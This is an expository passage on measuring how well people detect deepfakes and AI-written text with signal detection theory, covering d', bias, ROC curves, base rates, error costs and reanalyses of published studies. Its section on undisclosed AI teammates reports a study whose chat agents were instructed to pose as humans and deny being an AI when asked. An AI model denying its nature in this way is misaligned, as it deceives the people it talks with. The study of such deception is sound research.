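For judge A, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.40) is −0.25, which gives a d' of about 1.10 and a c of −0.29. For judge B, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.20) is −0.84, which again gives a d' of about 1.10 but a c of +0.29. The two judges are equally good at telling fakes from genuine videos, and the evaluator's opposite verdicts come entirely from where each judge puts the cut-off.

A hit rate alone can be misleading about skill. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that human observers recognised 84.7% of the AI portraits and 85.7% of the real photographs. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised 96.2% of the AI portraits, but it also called 68.2% of the real photographs AI. These rates give a sensitivity (d') of about 2.1 for the people and 1.3 for the model. Llama 4 Maverick erred in the other direction, accepting 98.5%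 of the real photographs but catching only 9.1% of the portraits made with ChatGPT-4o. An evaluator who replaces a human panel with a judge model therefore also replaces the panel's criterion, perhaps without noticing.

Separating skill from suspicion also helps in evaluating training courses, which can raise the number of fakes people catch just by making them wary. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports on a session that showed analysts 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones, which might well have taught them to say "AI" more often. Their d' rose by 0.36, while their criterion moved towards "AI" by 0.12, a shift small enough to be chance, so most of the improvement was in skill. Instructions, rewards and the rarity of fakes can also move a criterion.

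The TAKE IT DOWN Act's "indistinguishable" corresponds to a d' of zero, but a fake can be "likely to mislead" a trusting audience even when d' is well above zero.

### The ROC curve

If a judge could repeat the test with the cut-off in every possible place, each run would give one pair of rates. Plotting H against F for every run gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The rates for judges A and B are two points on the same curve. A judge with no skill produces the diagonal, where H always equals F, and a better judge's curve bends further towards the top left corner.

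The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen fake looks more fake to the judge than a randomly chosen genuine item. It is 0.5 for pure guessing and 1 for perfect separation. With two normal curves of equal width, the difference between the two pieces of evidence averages d' and has a standard deviation of √2, because the variances of two independent sources of noise add. So AUC = Φ(d'/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal probability, the inverse of z. For A and B, that is Φ(0.77), or about 0.78.

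A researcher can draw the ROC curve from a single test if judges answer on a scale from "definitely genuine" to "definitely fake". The researcher can place the cut-off between any two steps, and each placement gives a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. Judge models can supply a continuous score instead. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how language models tell AI-written from human-written texts, calculated the AUC from such scores and converted it to d' by multiplying z(AUC) by √2. The result does not depend on where a model sets its own cut-off. The study also tried to shift that cut-off by swapping the order of the answers and by telling the model that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. If the theory fits, neither change should affect sensitivity.

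The ratings also protect against a weakness in d', which assumes that the two curves are equally wide. Fakes may vary much more than genuine recordings, since a collection can include both crude face swaps and nearly flawless ones. Suppose the fake curve is centred 1.5 units above the genuine curve and is twice as wide. A judge with a cut-off 0.5 units above the centre of the genuine curve has a hit rate of 69% and a false-alarm rate of 31%, for a d' of 1.0. If the same judge moves the cut-off to 1.5, the rates become 50% and 7%, and d' rises to 1.5 even though the judge is no better at telling fakes from genuine recordings. The area under the full ROC curve is about 0.75 in both cases, so it is the safer measure when the fakes vary more than the genuine recordings.

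### One item at a time or two side by side

Researchers often show a judge a fake and a genuine item together and ask which is which. The same skill produces higher scores this way because the judge only has to decide which item looks more fake. The probability of a correct answer is Φ(d'/√2), which equals the AUC. When the judge sees one item at a time, the best possible score on a balanced set is Φ(d'/2). A judge with a d' of 1.10 therefore scores 78% side by side and at most 71% one at a time. A and B fall just short of 71% because neither puts the cut-off exactly in the middle.

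*Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (Somoray, Miller and Holmes, 2025), a review of 40 studies, cites an experiment with manipulated face images in which people scored 75.43% when they saw images side by side and 69.92% when they saw them one at a time. If the judges had no bias, those scores convert to a d' of 0.97 and 1.04. The gap of five and a half points is therefore roughly what the change of format produces by itself, and isn't evidence that comparison helps people see better. People scrolling through a feed seldom have the genuine version next to the fake, so a side-by-side score overstates how often they would recognise a fake.

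The conversion is also easy to leave out. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) gave each of 3,824 people a short story and two answers to a question about it, one from a person and one from a GPT model. People who had to pick out GPT-5's answer had a d' of 0.77, calculated as z(H) − z(F) with "the first one" as the positive response. Because the task showed two items, this difference has to be divided by √2 to put it on the single-item scale, which gives about 0.54. A reader who takes 0.77 for an ordinary d' would expect people to be right about 65% of the time when they see one answer at a time, but 61% is a better estimate.

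People also confuse "50% correct" with "50% of fakes caught". On a balanced set, guessing gets about 50% correct. A judge who catches 50% of fakes might be guessing, if the false-alarm rate is also 50%, or might be very good. If the judge wrongly flags only 2% of genuine items, d' is about 2.05, nearly twice that of judges A and B. In one study in Somoray's table, judges caught only 38% of fakes, but their precision was 81%, meaning that 81% of the items they called fake were fake. If half the items were fake, their false-alarm rate was about 9% and their d' about 1.0, so they were cautious and about as skilled as people who score 70%.

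### A false-alarm rate of zero

A judge who catches all ten fakes in a test has a hit rate of 1, and z(1) is infinite. The usual remedy is the log-linear correction, which calculates the hit rate as (hits + 0.5)/(fakes + 1) and adjusts the false-alarm rate in the same way. Ten hits out of ten then give a rate of 10.5/11, or about 0.955.

This is a sensible fix, but it limits d' to a maximum that depends on the length of the test. A perfect judge scores 3.38 with ten fakes and ten genuine items, and 5.16 with a hundred of each. Zhao and colleagues calculated d' separately for each pair of answers, with four judgements in each order, so no score could exceed 2.56. GPT-5 averaged 2.09 and 2.01 in its two tasks as a judge, close enough to the maximum that its real sensitivity may have been higher.

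A less careful repair can produce absurd numbers. In *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection*, Hasan, Saha and colleagues (2026) asked 271 people to rate silent five-second clips of talking faces, and reported a mean human d' of 7.01 and a mean recall (another name for the hit rate) of about 71%. An unbiased judge with a d' of 7 would make less than one mistake per 4,000 clips. A judge with the same d' who missed 29% of fakes would need a cut-off so strict that they called a genuine clip fake only about once in 20 billion. The test contained 40 genuine clips, counting high- and low-resolution versions separately, which is far too few to measure such a low rate.

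The handling of zero false alarms explains the figure. For six of the seven groups of deepfakes, the reported precision is 100%, so the panel labelled no genuine clip as fake. The published values of d' fit a calculation that replaced the false-alarm rate of zero with one in ten billion, for which z is −6.36. For the group with a hit rate of 67.5%, z(0.675) is 0.45, and adding 6.36 gives the reported 6.82 when rounding is left to the end. The other five groups match in the same way. The seventh, with a d' of 7.80, matches if its hit rate was 92.5%, a number that the paper prints under precision. The criterion listed for MesoNet, a detection program that labelled every clip fake, is also −6.36, which supports this explanation.

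The mean of 7.01 therefore reflects a constant in the code used to calculate it. Substituting one in a million would have given a mean of about 5.4. The log-linear correction gives about 2.9, and the paper's own AUC of 0.93 implies about 2.1. Either of these last two would still be a strong result. But zero false alarms among 40 clips is compatible with a true rate as high as 7%, and no correction can narrow that range without more data.

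Even the corrected figure describes a group's averaged judgment, not an individual viewer's. Hasan and colleagues averaged the ratings for each clip, about 17 of them, before comparing people with detection programs, so the hit rates move in steps of one clip in forty. A recall of 71% means that the crowd's average verdict was right for 71% of the fakes, not that 29% of viewers were fooled. Averaging cancels individual errors. If 17 judges made completely independent errors, averaging would multiply their d' by about four, though real judges gain less because the same convincing clip tends to fool many of them. The reasonable observer in law watches alone, so a crowd's score overstates how well that observer would do.

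### Adding judges together

A panel's results need some method of combination, and the two obvious ones both go wrong. The first is to pool all the answers and calculate a single d'. Suppose two judges each have a d' of 2.0, but one is so suspicious that she calls half the genuine items fake, and the other so trusting that he misses half the fakes. Pooling their answers gives a hit rate of 74%, a false-alarm rate of 26% and a d' of 1.28. The panel looks much less skilled than either of its members, because pooling treats their disagreement about the cut-off as if it were noise in what they saw. (Pooling is perfectly suitable for the misled share itself, which is a plain count of people.)

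The second method calculates d' for each judge and then averages the results. It avoids that problem, but individual scores based on few answers are unreliable and depend heavily on the correction for perfect scores. They also exaggerate the differences between people. In *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), each participant classified 18 videos as AI-generated or human-made. Average accuracy was 62%, with a mean d' of 0.66 and almost no bias, but individual accuracy ranged from 22% to 100%. Luck could explain much of that range, so the top scorers may not be unusually skilled. The standard deviation was 14 percentage points, and luck alone would produce about 11 if every participant had a 62% chance of classifying each video correctly.

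Test items differ from one another, just as judges do. *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis* (Zloteanu and Vuorre, 2024) discusses experiments in which judges decide whether a filmed speaker is lying. Some speakers seem dishonest whatever they say, and a few lie so poorly that nearly everybody catches them. In a small set of videos, one or two such speakers can create an apparent effect or hide a real one. An analysis that averages over the videos applies only to those videos, but researchers usually want to know about lies in general.

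Their alternative is a mixed model fitted to the individual answers. On the z scale, the probability of answering "lie" is −c + d'/2 when the speaker is lying and −c − d'/2 when the speaker is truthful. Each judge has their own c and d', and each video has its own adjustment for how dishonest the speaker seems. These are called random effects because the model treats the judges and videos as samples from larger populations. The estimates for a judge with few answers use information from the rest of the panel, which pulls extreme scores towards the average and removes the need for a correction when a judge has made no false alarms.

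The results are usually less certain than those of older methods, but they reflect the actual uncertainty more accurately. Zloteanu and Vuorre demonstrated the model on artificial data built to resemble a real experiment, with 106 judges and 40 videos. The criterion was 0.27, which indicates a moderate tendency to believe people. Sensitivity was almost exactly zero, but its plausible range ran from −0.35 to 0.38, which is wide for 4,240 answers. Part of this uncertainty comes from having only 40 videos, and that part would remain even with another thousand judges.

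A panel's responses to a single fake give a hit rate but no false-alarm rate, so an evaluator can't calculate d' from them alone. To reach a verdict on one particular output, the evaluator must also show the panel comparable genuine items, and the verdict will depend partly on which ones the evaluator chooses.

A researcher who only wants to know which group did better can often use either percentage correct or sensitivity. *How Analytic Approaches Shape Deception Detection Results* reanalysed 14 lie-detection experiments with 2,349 respondents and 32,776 judgements, and found an almost perfect correlation between the two. However, the raw and signal-detection measures of bias diverged, and judges A and B had different misled shares because their biases differed.

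### Undisclosed AI teammates

In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) applied these measures to live conversation. Participants joined ten-minute text chats in groups of three to rank survival equipment, debate a self-driving-car dilemma or invent a film plot. Each group included zero, one or two AI agents. The researchers instructed the agents to write casually, make occasional spelling mistakes and deny being an AI if asked. Participants learned that a teammate might be an AI only after the chat, when the researchers asked them to label each teammate "human", "AI" or "not sure".

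The 786 participants gave 1,572 judgements. They labelled 217 of 685 AI teammates as AI, a hit rate of 0.317, and 245 of 887 human teammates as AI, a false-alarm rate of 0.276. The resulting d' is 0.117, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.007 to 0.257. Even at the top of that interval, an unbiased judge would be right only about 55% of the time. Participants labelled 52% of the AI teammates as human, but they labelled only 56% of the human teammates as human. An evaluator who had tested AI teammates alone would have reported only the 52% figure, and might have attributed it to the agents' acting.

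This calculation, which includes both kinds of teammate and both error rates, is the right one for the panel as a whole, but some of the accompanying numbers need care. Yan and colleagues describe the bias towards "human" as slight because their measure of it, β, was 1.065, where 1 is neutral. But the logarithm of β equals the criterion, c, multiplied by d', so when d' is close to zero, β stays close to 1 however lopsided the answers are. Here c is just over 0.5, which indicates a substantial reluctance to say "AI". Part of this comes from the 257 "not sure" answers, which remain in the totals and so count as failures to say "AI". Without them, c falls to about 0.37, while d' barely changes, at 0.12.

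The study's data also cannot support the claim that detection was uniformly poor across participants. Each participant judged only two teammates, which is too few to reveal a skilled minority. In a group with one AI, the corrected d' is 1.35 for someone who labelled both teammates correctly, −1.35 for someone who got both wrong, and 0 for anyone who gave both the same label. The average also includes people whose teammates were both human or both AI, for whom d' is meaningless. The confidence interval for the whole panel treats every answer as independent, although teammates often judged the same agent after the same conversation. A mixed model would have accounted for this dependence better and might have given a wider interval.

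The conversations did contain enough information to identify the AI teammates. A statistical model that used features of the writing, such as the variety of vocabulary and the share of small grammatical words, identified AI teammates in groups it had not seen before with an AUC of 0.983. In groups with one AI, it picked the right member 95% of the time. Participants were more likely to suspect teammates who replied quickly, but within these mixed groups reply speed did not reliably distinguish AI from human teammates.

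Zhao and colleagues distinguish two ways people can fail such a test. In a failure of encoding, the human and AI outputs are so alike that no observer could separate them. In a failure of readout, the outputs contain clues that the judge does not use. The chat experiment was largely a failure of readout. A low d' therefore measures how poorly a particular audience separated particular material, and it does not prove that the material contains no clues. The distinction makes little difference to a reasonable-observer test, because people who overlook a clue hold the same false belief as people who never had one. It matters more to a platform deciding whether automatic labels could help.

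### Why published scores are hard to compare

Somoray and colleagues searched for studies of human deepfake detection up to December 2023 but did not combine the results because the measures varied so much. In studies that asked people directly whether an item was fake, average accuracy ranged from 57.6% to 75.43%, but these figures mix tests of single items with tests of side-by-side pairs. Thirteen studies used rating scales, for questions ranging from how authentic a video seemed to how believable a politician's statement was. In other studies, researchers did not mention fakes and recorded whether participants raised any suspicion, with detection rates from 0% to 83.5%. Several studies used measures from machine learning, including precision, which depends on how many fakes the test contained as well as on the judges.

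The review also uses the term "false negative" inconsistently. Its table defines a false negative as a deepfake that someone classified as authentic, but its discussion of morphed faces uses the term for a real photograph that someone called fake. A reader who applied the second definition to the table would read the results backwards.

The reviewers recommend reporting accuracy separately for real and fake items, stating the accuracy expected by chance, and publishing all four counts. Anyone can then calculate H, F, d' and c from the counts, whichever the original researchers preferred. The reviewers' advice to avoid rating scales is less convincing. They object that such scales make it hard to calculate a hit rate, which is true when the question is a vague one about credibility. But a scale that runs from "definitely fake" to "definitely real" gives a hit rate at every step and allows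 a researcher to draw the ROC curve, provided that the paper reports the number of answers at each step separately for real and fake items.

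## How the share of fakes changes what people catch

In most laboratory tests of detection, half the items are fake. Outside the laboratory, a moderator who works through user complaints may see a fake every few minutes, while someone who watches one broadcaster's news may go months without seeing any. The base rate is the share of fakes among all the items a judge sees. A lower base rate makes each accusation less likely to be right even if judges answer exactly as before, and it can also change how they answer.

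### What an accusation is worth

Suppose viewers catch 73.3% of fakes and wrongly flag 28.1% of genuine videos as fake. If they watch 1,000 videos and half are fake, they flag about 367 fakes and 141 genuine videos, so 72% of the videos they flag are fake. If only 100 of the 1,000 are fake, they flag 73 fakes and 253 genuine videos, and 22% of the videos they flag are fake. If ten are fake, they flag 7 fakes and 278 genuine videos, and fewer than 3% of the videos they flag are fake.

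Bayes' rule gives the same results for any base rate p, hit rate H and false-alarm rate F:

P(fake, given a "fake" verdict) = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

When viewers judge a video to be genuine, they are wrong 27% of the time if half the videos are fake, 4% of the time if one in ten is fake, and 0.4% of the time if one in a hundred is fake. The viewers are the same in all three cases, so the error rate falls only because fakes are rarer.

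A figure such as "72% of the panel's accusations were correct" therefore depends on the share of fakes among the videos as well as on the panel's ability to spot them. To estimate how often accusations would be correct on a real platform, an evaluator can put that platform's share of fakes into the formula, but the estimate holds only if people there would have the same hit and false-alarm rates as the panel.

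### Fewer fakes, fewer caught

The two rates in this example come from *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility* (Josephs, Fosco and Oliva, 2024), which tested whether they hold under conditions closer to ordinary browsing. The study used 300 genuine clips of people's faces and 300 deepfakes made from them, all silent and 12 seconds long. The team removed deepfakes with obvious faults and those that nobody could have told from the original, so the absolute scores depend partly on that selection.

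Five groups of 180 people judged clips one at a time. In the baseline group, half the clips were fake and there was no time limit. Each of the other groups had one difference: only one clip in five was fake, the clip disappeared after two seconds, the viewer had to count odd digits flashing on the screen, or heavy compression blurred the picture. Everyone learned after each answer whether it was right.

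| Condition | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c | Majority verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 73.3% | 28% | 1.29 | −0.01 | 84% |
| One fake in five | 54.8% | 16% | 1.19 | 0.48 | 82% |
| Two-second clips | 65.3% | 28% | 1.04 | 0.11 | 82% |
| Counting digits | 67.4% | 31% | 1.03 | 0.03 | 80% |
| Blurred video | 65.5% | 40% | about 0.7 | −0.08 | 72% |

All four changes lowered the hit rate, and making fakes rarer lowered it most. Rarity raised viewers' criterion (c), the amount of evidence they wanted before saying "fake", but did not significantly change their sensitivity (d'). Distraction, blurring and shorter clips made the fakes harder to see, and shorter clips also raised the criterion slightly.

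The paper's appendix gives a d' of 4.57 for blurred video, which would mean near-perfect detection. This is almost certainly a copying error, because the next appendix gives the same number as the size of a different effect, and the hit and false-alarm rates imply a d' of about 0.7, as the table shows. The preprint, *Artifact magnification on deepfake videos increases human detection and subjective confidence* (2023), also swapped two test results, giving the larger change in criterion to the two-second clips and the smaller one to rare fakes. The published version assigns them correctly (t = 11.0 for rare fakes and 3.22 for short clips), as the criteria of 0.48 and 0.11 confirm.

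When fakes became rarer, viewers missed many more of them, but overall accuracy rose from about 73% to 78% because they mistook fewer genuine clips for fakes, and genuine clips were now four-fifths of the total. Someone who answered "real" every time would have scored 80%, so percentage correct is a poor way to judge a panel when fakes are rare.

Majority verdicts, which take the most common answer to each clip, fell only from 84% to 82% correct. Josephs and colleagues suggest that crowds are less affected by poor viewing conditions than individuals are. The evidence for rare fakes is weaker than it looks, because the 82% combines real and fake clips. If one in five of those clips was fake, a crowd that called every clip real would have scored 80%.

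### Missed hazards and missed weapons

Psychologists know this pattern from visual search as the low-prevalence effect. People looking for weapons in X-rayed luggage or abnormalities in medical scans miss a larger share of them when they are rare. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, showed that the effect also occurs with moving scenes. Sixteen drivers watched dashboard-camera clips lasting a third of a second and reported whether each contained a hazard, such as a pedestrian in the road. The drivers missed 18.2% of the hazards when half the clips had one, and 39.7% when only 4% did. Their false alarm rate fell from 8.6% to 1.4%, and d' did not change significantly.

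Follow-up experiments tested several explanations. Letting people correct an answer they had given by pressing the wrong key did not remove the effect, so habit in the fingers was not the cause. Nor did a warning help. In a version with hazards in 10% or 1% of clips, the researchers told half the participants about the effect and asked them to guard against it, but they missed about as many hazards as the others. Across both groups, misses rose from 36.6% to 56.9% as hazards became rarer. (The 1% session contained only five hazards, so one miss moved a person's score by 20 points.)

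Feedback made a large difference. When participants no longer learned after each clip whether they had been right, they missed 26.6% of rare hazards and 23.6% of common ones, a gap that could be due to chance. In other experiments without feedback, people have even become more willing to report a target as it grew rarer. As blue patches became scarce, for instance, they began to call ambiguous purple patches blue.

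This limits what we can conclude from the deepfake result. The viewers who caught only 54.8% of fakes when fakes were rare received constant feedback, so they could learn how rare fakes were. People scrolling through a feed seldom find out whether a video was genuine, so their criterion may depend more on how many fakes they expect than on the true proportion. An evaluator who lowers the base rate in a test therefore has to decide what to tell the panel about that rate.

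### The cut-off with the fewest errors

A judge who misses many rare fakes is not necessarily careless. Signal detection theory provides a way to calculate the cut-off that minimizes mistakes.

Put zero on the evidence scale midway between the two bell curves, so that the genuine curve has its centre at −d'/2 and the fake curve at +d'/2. At any point x on the scale, the fake curve is e^(d'x) times as high as the genuine one. That ratio measures how strongly the evidence favours "fake", but the judge must also allow for how common fakes are. An item at x is more likely to be fake than genuine only if

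p · e^(d'x) > 1 − p

Taking logarithms and dividing by d' gives the cut-off that minimises errors when both kinds cost the same:

c = ln((1 − p)/p) / d'

When half the items are fake, the logarithm is zero and the best cut-off is in the middle. As fakes become rarer, the cut-off moves towards the "fake" end of the scale, so the judge needs stronger evidence before calling an item fake. It moves further for less skilled judges. The table shows the best possible results for a judge with a d' of 1.2, which is about what the baseline hit and false-alarm rates in the deepfake experiment imply.

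| Share of fakes | Best c | Fakes caught | Genuine items accused | Errors per 1,000 items | Errors if the judge always says "genuine" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 73% | 27% | 274 | 500 |
| 20% | 1.16 | 29% | 4% | 174 | 200 |
| 10% | 1.83 | 11% | 0.8% | 96 | 100 |
| 1% | 3.83 | 0.06% | almost none | 10 | 10 |

With one fake in ten, the best possible judge catches only about 11% of the fakes. This judge does barely better than someone who never looks, but trying to catch more fakes would add more false accusations than correct catches. Keeping the cut-off in the middle would catch 73% of the fakes but nearly triple total errors, from 96 to 274.

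Rarity matters much less when fakes are easy to recognise. At the same base rate, a judge with a d' of 3 should catch 78% of them. Josephs and colleagues showed other participants deepfakes that a program had distorted until the faces rippled. These participants had a d' of nearly 4 and caught 95.1% of the fakes when half the clips were fake and 94.9% when one in five was.

People usually move their cut-off in the right direction but not far enough. When one clip in five was an ordinary deepfake, viewers had an average criterion of 0.48, but about 1.16 would have minimised their errors. They caught fewer fakes than the baseline group, but still almost twice as many as they would have with the error-minimising criterion, and they wrongly labelled four times as many genuine clips as fake. The drivers came closer, with a criterion of 0.99 against a best value of about 1.26.

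When fakes are rare and the evidence is weak, a careful person will accept most of the fakes they see, so it can be reasonable to believe a fake. An evaluator therefore can't excuse a convincing output by arguing that anyone who believed it was careless. If half the videos in a test were fake, the evaluator also can't assume that the share of fakes that mislead people would be as low among people who rarely see fakes.

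The argument doesn't justify believing everything, because the relevant base rate is the share of fakes among items like the one the viewer is looking at. Fakes may be rare among all videos but common among advertisements in which a celebrity promises to double people's money. A reasonable person would notice the difference and doubt such an advertisement on less evidence. Panel members therefore need to see the account name, the caption and the surrounding posts to form the expectations that real viewers would.

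### When one mistake costs more than the other

The table treats a missed fake and a false accusation as equally bad, which they seldom are. Kosovicheva and colleagues note that in decision theory the best criterion depends on the payoffs for each response as well as on how often targets occur. If the two errors have different costs, the formula gains one term:

c = [ln((1 − p)/p) + ln(cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)] / d'

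Suppose again that one item in ten is fake and d' is 1.2. If missing a fake is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the two logarithms cancel and the best cut-off returns to the middle, where the judge catches 73% of fakes. If a false alarm is three times as bad as a miss, the best cut-off is so strict that the judge catches fewer than 2%. An editor checking footage of a massacre might be in that position, because a false alarm would mean rejecting real evidence as fabricated.

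A finance clerk who receives telephone instructions in the managing director's voice is in the opposite position. Perhaps only one such call in a hundred is a clone, but paying a fraudster might be a thousand times worse than having to ring the director back. The clerk should then be suspicious enough to doubt 99% of clones and 91% of genuine calls. In practice, it is sensible to ring back every time, and careless not to, even though almost every call is genuine.

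Whether it is reasonable to be fooled therefore depends on what the person stood to lose and how easily they could have checked. Typical panels leave this out. Participants in the deepfake experiment received an hourly wage however they answered, so a miss and a false alarm had the same consequences for them. Their criterion for calling something fake may be a poor guide to how they would respond to a caller asking for their savings.

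### Warned and unwarned viewers

People's expectations can also change while the true frequency of fakes stays the same. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023) showed British adults a one-minute interview to familiarise them with the actor Tom Cruise, then five short videos of him. One group saw five genuine videos. A second saw four of these and a well-made deepfake, without any warning. A third saw the same set as the second, but was first told what deepfakes are and that at least one of the five videos was fake. Each group had about 360 people.

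Afterwards, the researchers asked the two unwarned groups whether anything had seemed out of the ordinary. Of those who had seen only genuine videos, 34.1% said yes, compared with 32.9% of those who had seen the deepfake. With a margin of error of about seven points, the deepfake could have had a small effect, but it clearly did not alarm many people. In both groups, the video people most often found odd was a genuine one.

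The warned group had to say which videos were fake, and only 21.6% picked the deepfake and nothing else. Another 45% picked more than one video, so they marked at least one genuine recording as fake. Of those who chose a single video, 39.3% chose correctly, better than the 20% expected from guessing.

The 21.6% figure includes only people who judged all five videos correctly. Someone who selected both the deepfake and a genuine video caught the fake but counts as a failure, so the share who caught the deepfake could be anywhere between 21.6% and about 67%. Judging all five correctly is also hard. Lewis and colleagues calculate that a viewer who is right about each video 65% of the time would get five in a row right only 12% of the time.

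Their suggestion that the warning spread suspicion to genuine videos is plausible, but the design can't establish it. The warned and unwarned groups answered different questions, the words "at least one" invited people to choose several, and no group received a warning before seeing only genuine videos. The unwarned groups provide more direct evidence that people can be more suspicious without being measurably better at detection. People who already knew about deepfakes were 11.6 percentage points more likely to report something odd, and younger people were also more likely to do so, but neither kind of viewer was significantly more likely to report it when a deepfake was present.

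An evaluator can ask people whether a video is fake, or show it to them without warning and find out later what they believed. Asking prompts people to look for signs of fakery, which few viewers would do on their own, so it measures what they can detect when they try. Most deception happens to people who haven't been asked to look for it, so showing the video without warning is a better model of their situation.

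### Believing by default

Research on lying may explain why unprompted viewers are so trusting. According to truth-default theory, which Levine summarises in *Deception and Deception Detection*, people presume that others are honest unless something makes them suspicious. This presumption makes communication efficient and is usually correct because most messages are honest, but it leaves people vulnerable to the occasional lie.

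Researchers usually measure this truth bias as the share of all messages that people judge honest. The bias produces what Levine calls the veracity effect, in which people judge truths correctly more often than lies. According to *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars*, Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis of more than 200 studies found that people correctly recognised 61% of truths and 47% of lies, or 54% overall. In the terms used for fakes, that is a hit rate of 47% and a false-alarm rate of 39%, which gives a d' of only about 0.2.

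The overall figure of 54% depends on the mix of messages in the experiments. The Park-Levine model predicts accuracy for any other mix:

accuracy = (accuracy on truths × share of truths) + (accuracy on lies × share of lies)

Based on the meta-analysis figures, people's accuracy would be about 60% if 90% of messages were honest and 48% if 90% were lies, even though their ability to tell truths from lies is the same in both cases. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) calls the 50-50 mix "ubiquitous" in this field, so the familiar 54% accuracy figure applies to a mix that people rarely encounter.

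Levine, Clare and colleagues tested the Park-Levine model in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 people, reported in *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*. Accuracy rose in a straight line with the proportion of honest messages, whether the judges took part in the conversation or only watched. *Base Rates, Deception Detection, and Deception Theory*, a later reply to the communication researcher Judee Burgoon, describes the remaining dispute. On the Park-Levine account, truth bias leaves people insensitive to deception, while Interpersonal Deception Theory holds that they do respond to whether a speaker is honest.

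Overall accuracy changes in a straight line with the share of lies only if judges' accuracy on truths and their accuracy on lies each stay constant. The deepfake viewers' rates changed with the mix. With one fake in five, their baseline rates would have predicted 72% correct, but they scored 78% because they had shifted their criterion for calling something fake. The model works best when people cannot learn how common lies are, as is the case for most people online.

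Stel and van Dijk favour another explanation of truth bias. Their *Response* (2021) to a commentary by Levine draws on the theory that people who lack good cues make an educated guess, based on the fact that most communication is honest. They treat trust as a conclusion, whereas Levine treats it as the starting point. On both accounts, trust makes sense when lies are rare. With a d' of 0.2 and one lie in ten messages, the error-minimising cut-off is about 11, so far out that the judge would never accuse anybody.

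Distrust does not make up for poor evidence either. Stel and van Dijk report that people they had made distrustful became less accurate at judging both truths and lies.

### Thirty judgements in a row

Panels often judge many items in succession, which may itself change their answers. In *Interrupting the Chain*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked 504 people to rate news texts on two scales, one from human-written to machine-written and the other from legitimate to fake. Participants' accuracy at detecting fake news fell from 71.2% over their first ten responses to 60.9% over responses 21 to 30. Their accuracy at judging whether a machine had written the text stayed near 56%. The researchers call this an "asymmetric cognitive fatigue" effect and suggest that judging content may be more tiring than judging origin.

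That conclusion is premature, and Loth and colleagues call the finding exploratory. Participants made 2,438 judgements, fewer than five each on average. If everyone made at least one, no more than 96 people could have reached a 21st. The later figure therefore comes from a small and unusually persistent group, who may have been worse at the task from the start. Showing fatigue would require comparing the same people's early and late answers.

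The comparison between origin and content has another weakness. The counts given for six of the seven language models add up to 2,355 judgements, which leaves hardly any for human-written texts. The 56% for origin is therefore close to a hit rate, with too few human-written texts to estimate false alarms, and 50% is not the right benchmark for guessing. The models were also old by 2026, the newest being GPT-4o. Consistent with the warning experiment, people who said they were more familiar with fake news were somewhat more suspicious of the texts but hardly more accurate.

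Until a study separates the effects of fatigue from those of dropout, evaluators can guard against both by keeping sessions short and randomising the order of items, so that no output is always judged last.

### How much of the web AI has written

An evaluator needs an actual base rate to apply this arithmetic outside a laboratory. The best available figures measure AI authorship of text on web pages. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They estimate that about 24% of pages with a reasonable amount of text contained AI-generated or AI-edited writing in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The share was 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English. It was 29.5% on .com sites and about 6% on .gov and .edu sites.

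The Pew Research Center found a much lower share in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026). Of 10,000 English-language pages collected in July 2026, 10% showed significant signs of AI authorship. Many of the pages sampled were older than ChatGPT, and the share was over a third among those published after its release.

Both studies used Open Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. Pew reports the share of pages it flagged, while Visokay and colleagues correct for its mistakes. They treat almost every flag on pages from before 2022 as a false alarm, and use texts of known origin to estimate how much AI writing the program misses. They estimate that it catches about 72.5% of English texts written entirely by AI. Applying that rate to Pew's result would raise it only from 10% to about 14%, so most of the gap between the studies must have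 other causes. One is probably a difference in how strictly the program was set. It flagged about 1% of .com pages from 2021 in Pew's analysis, but 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022 in the other study. A stricter setting in Pew's analysis would also have missed more AI text.

The 10% and 24% figures could serve as rough base rates for judging a web page's origin, although they also count pages that a person wrote and an AI only edited. They aren't base rates of deception, because a bakery may use a chatbot to write a page that gives its correct opening hours, and people can write false pages without any help. The figures don't measure how many pages are false or how many readers would mind who wrote them.

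Both studies also count pages, whereas a base rate for an audience should count what people see. In August 2026, AI-generated or edited text appeared on 27.5% of pages from the least connected sites but only 11.6% of pages from the most connected ones, which include large platforms and institutions and probably attract far more readers per page. Pew Research Center adds that the archive probably underrepresents sites behind paywalls or logins. That leaves out much of social media and all private messages. Neither study covers video or voice. An evaluator without a measured base rate for a setting can still run the panel at two or three base rates and report the hit and false-alarm rates for each.

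## Differences between judges

Even with a realistic share of fakes, an evaluator choosing a panel has to decide whose reaction counts, and needs to know how much people differ in skill and in trust.

### Ordinary people in three countries

In mid-2022, Frank, Herbert and colleagues surveyed 3,002 people in the United States, Germany and China for their preregistered study, *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (2023). Each participant rated voices, faces or short news articles, half of them real, on a scale from "definitely non-human" to "definitely human". The fakes came from Tacotron 2 (speech), StyleGAN2 (faces) and GPT-3 (text). These models are now old, so the survey is a poor guide to how convincing current fakes are, but it shows how panels can differ.

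Accuracy was close to chance for everything except German audio, ranging from 46% to 50% for faces and from 51% to 54% for text. It was 59% for German audio, and the researchers suspect that the synthetic German voices sounded worse.

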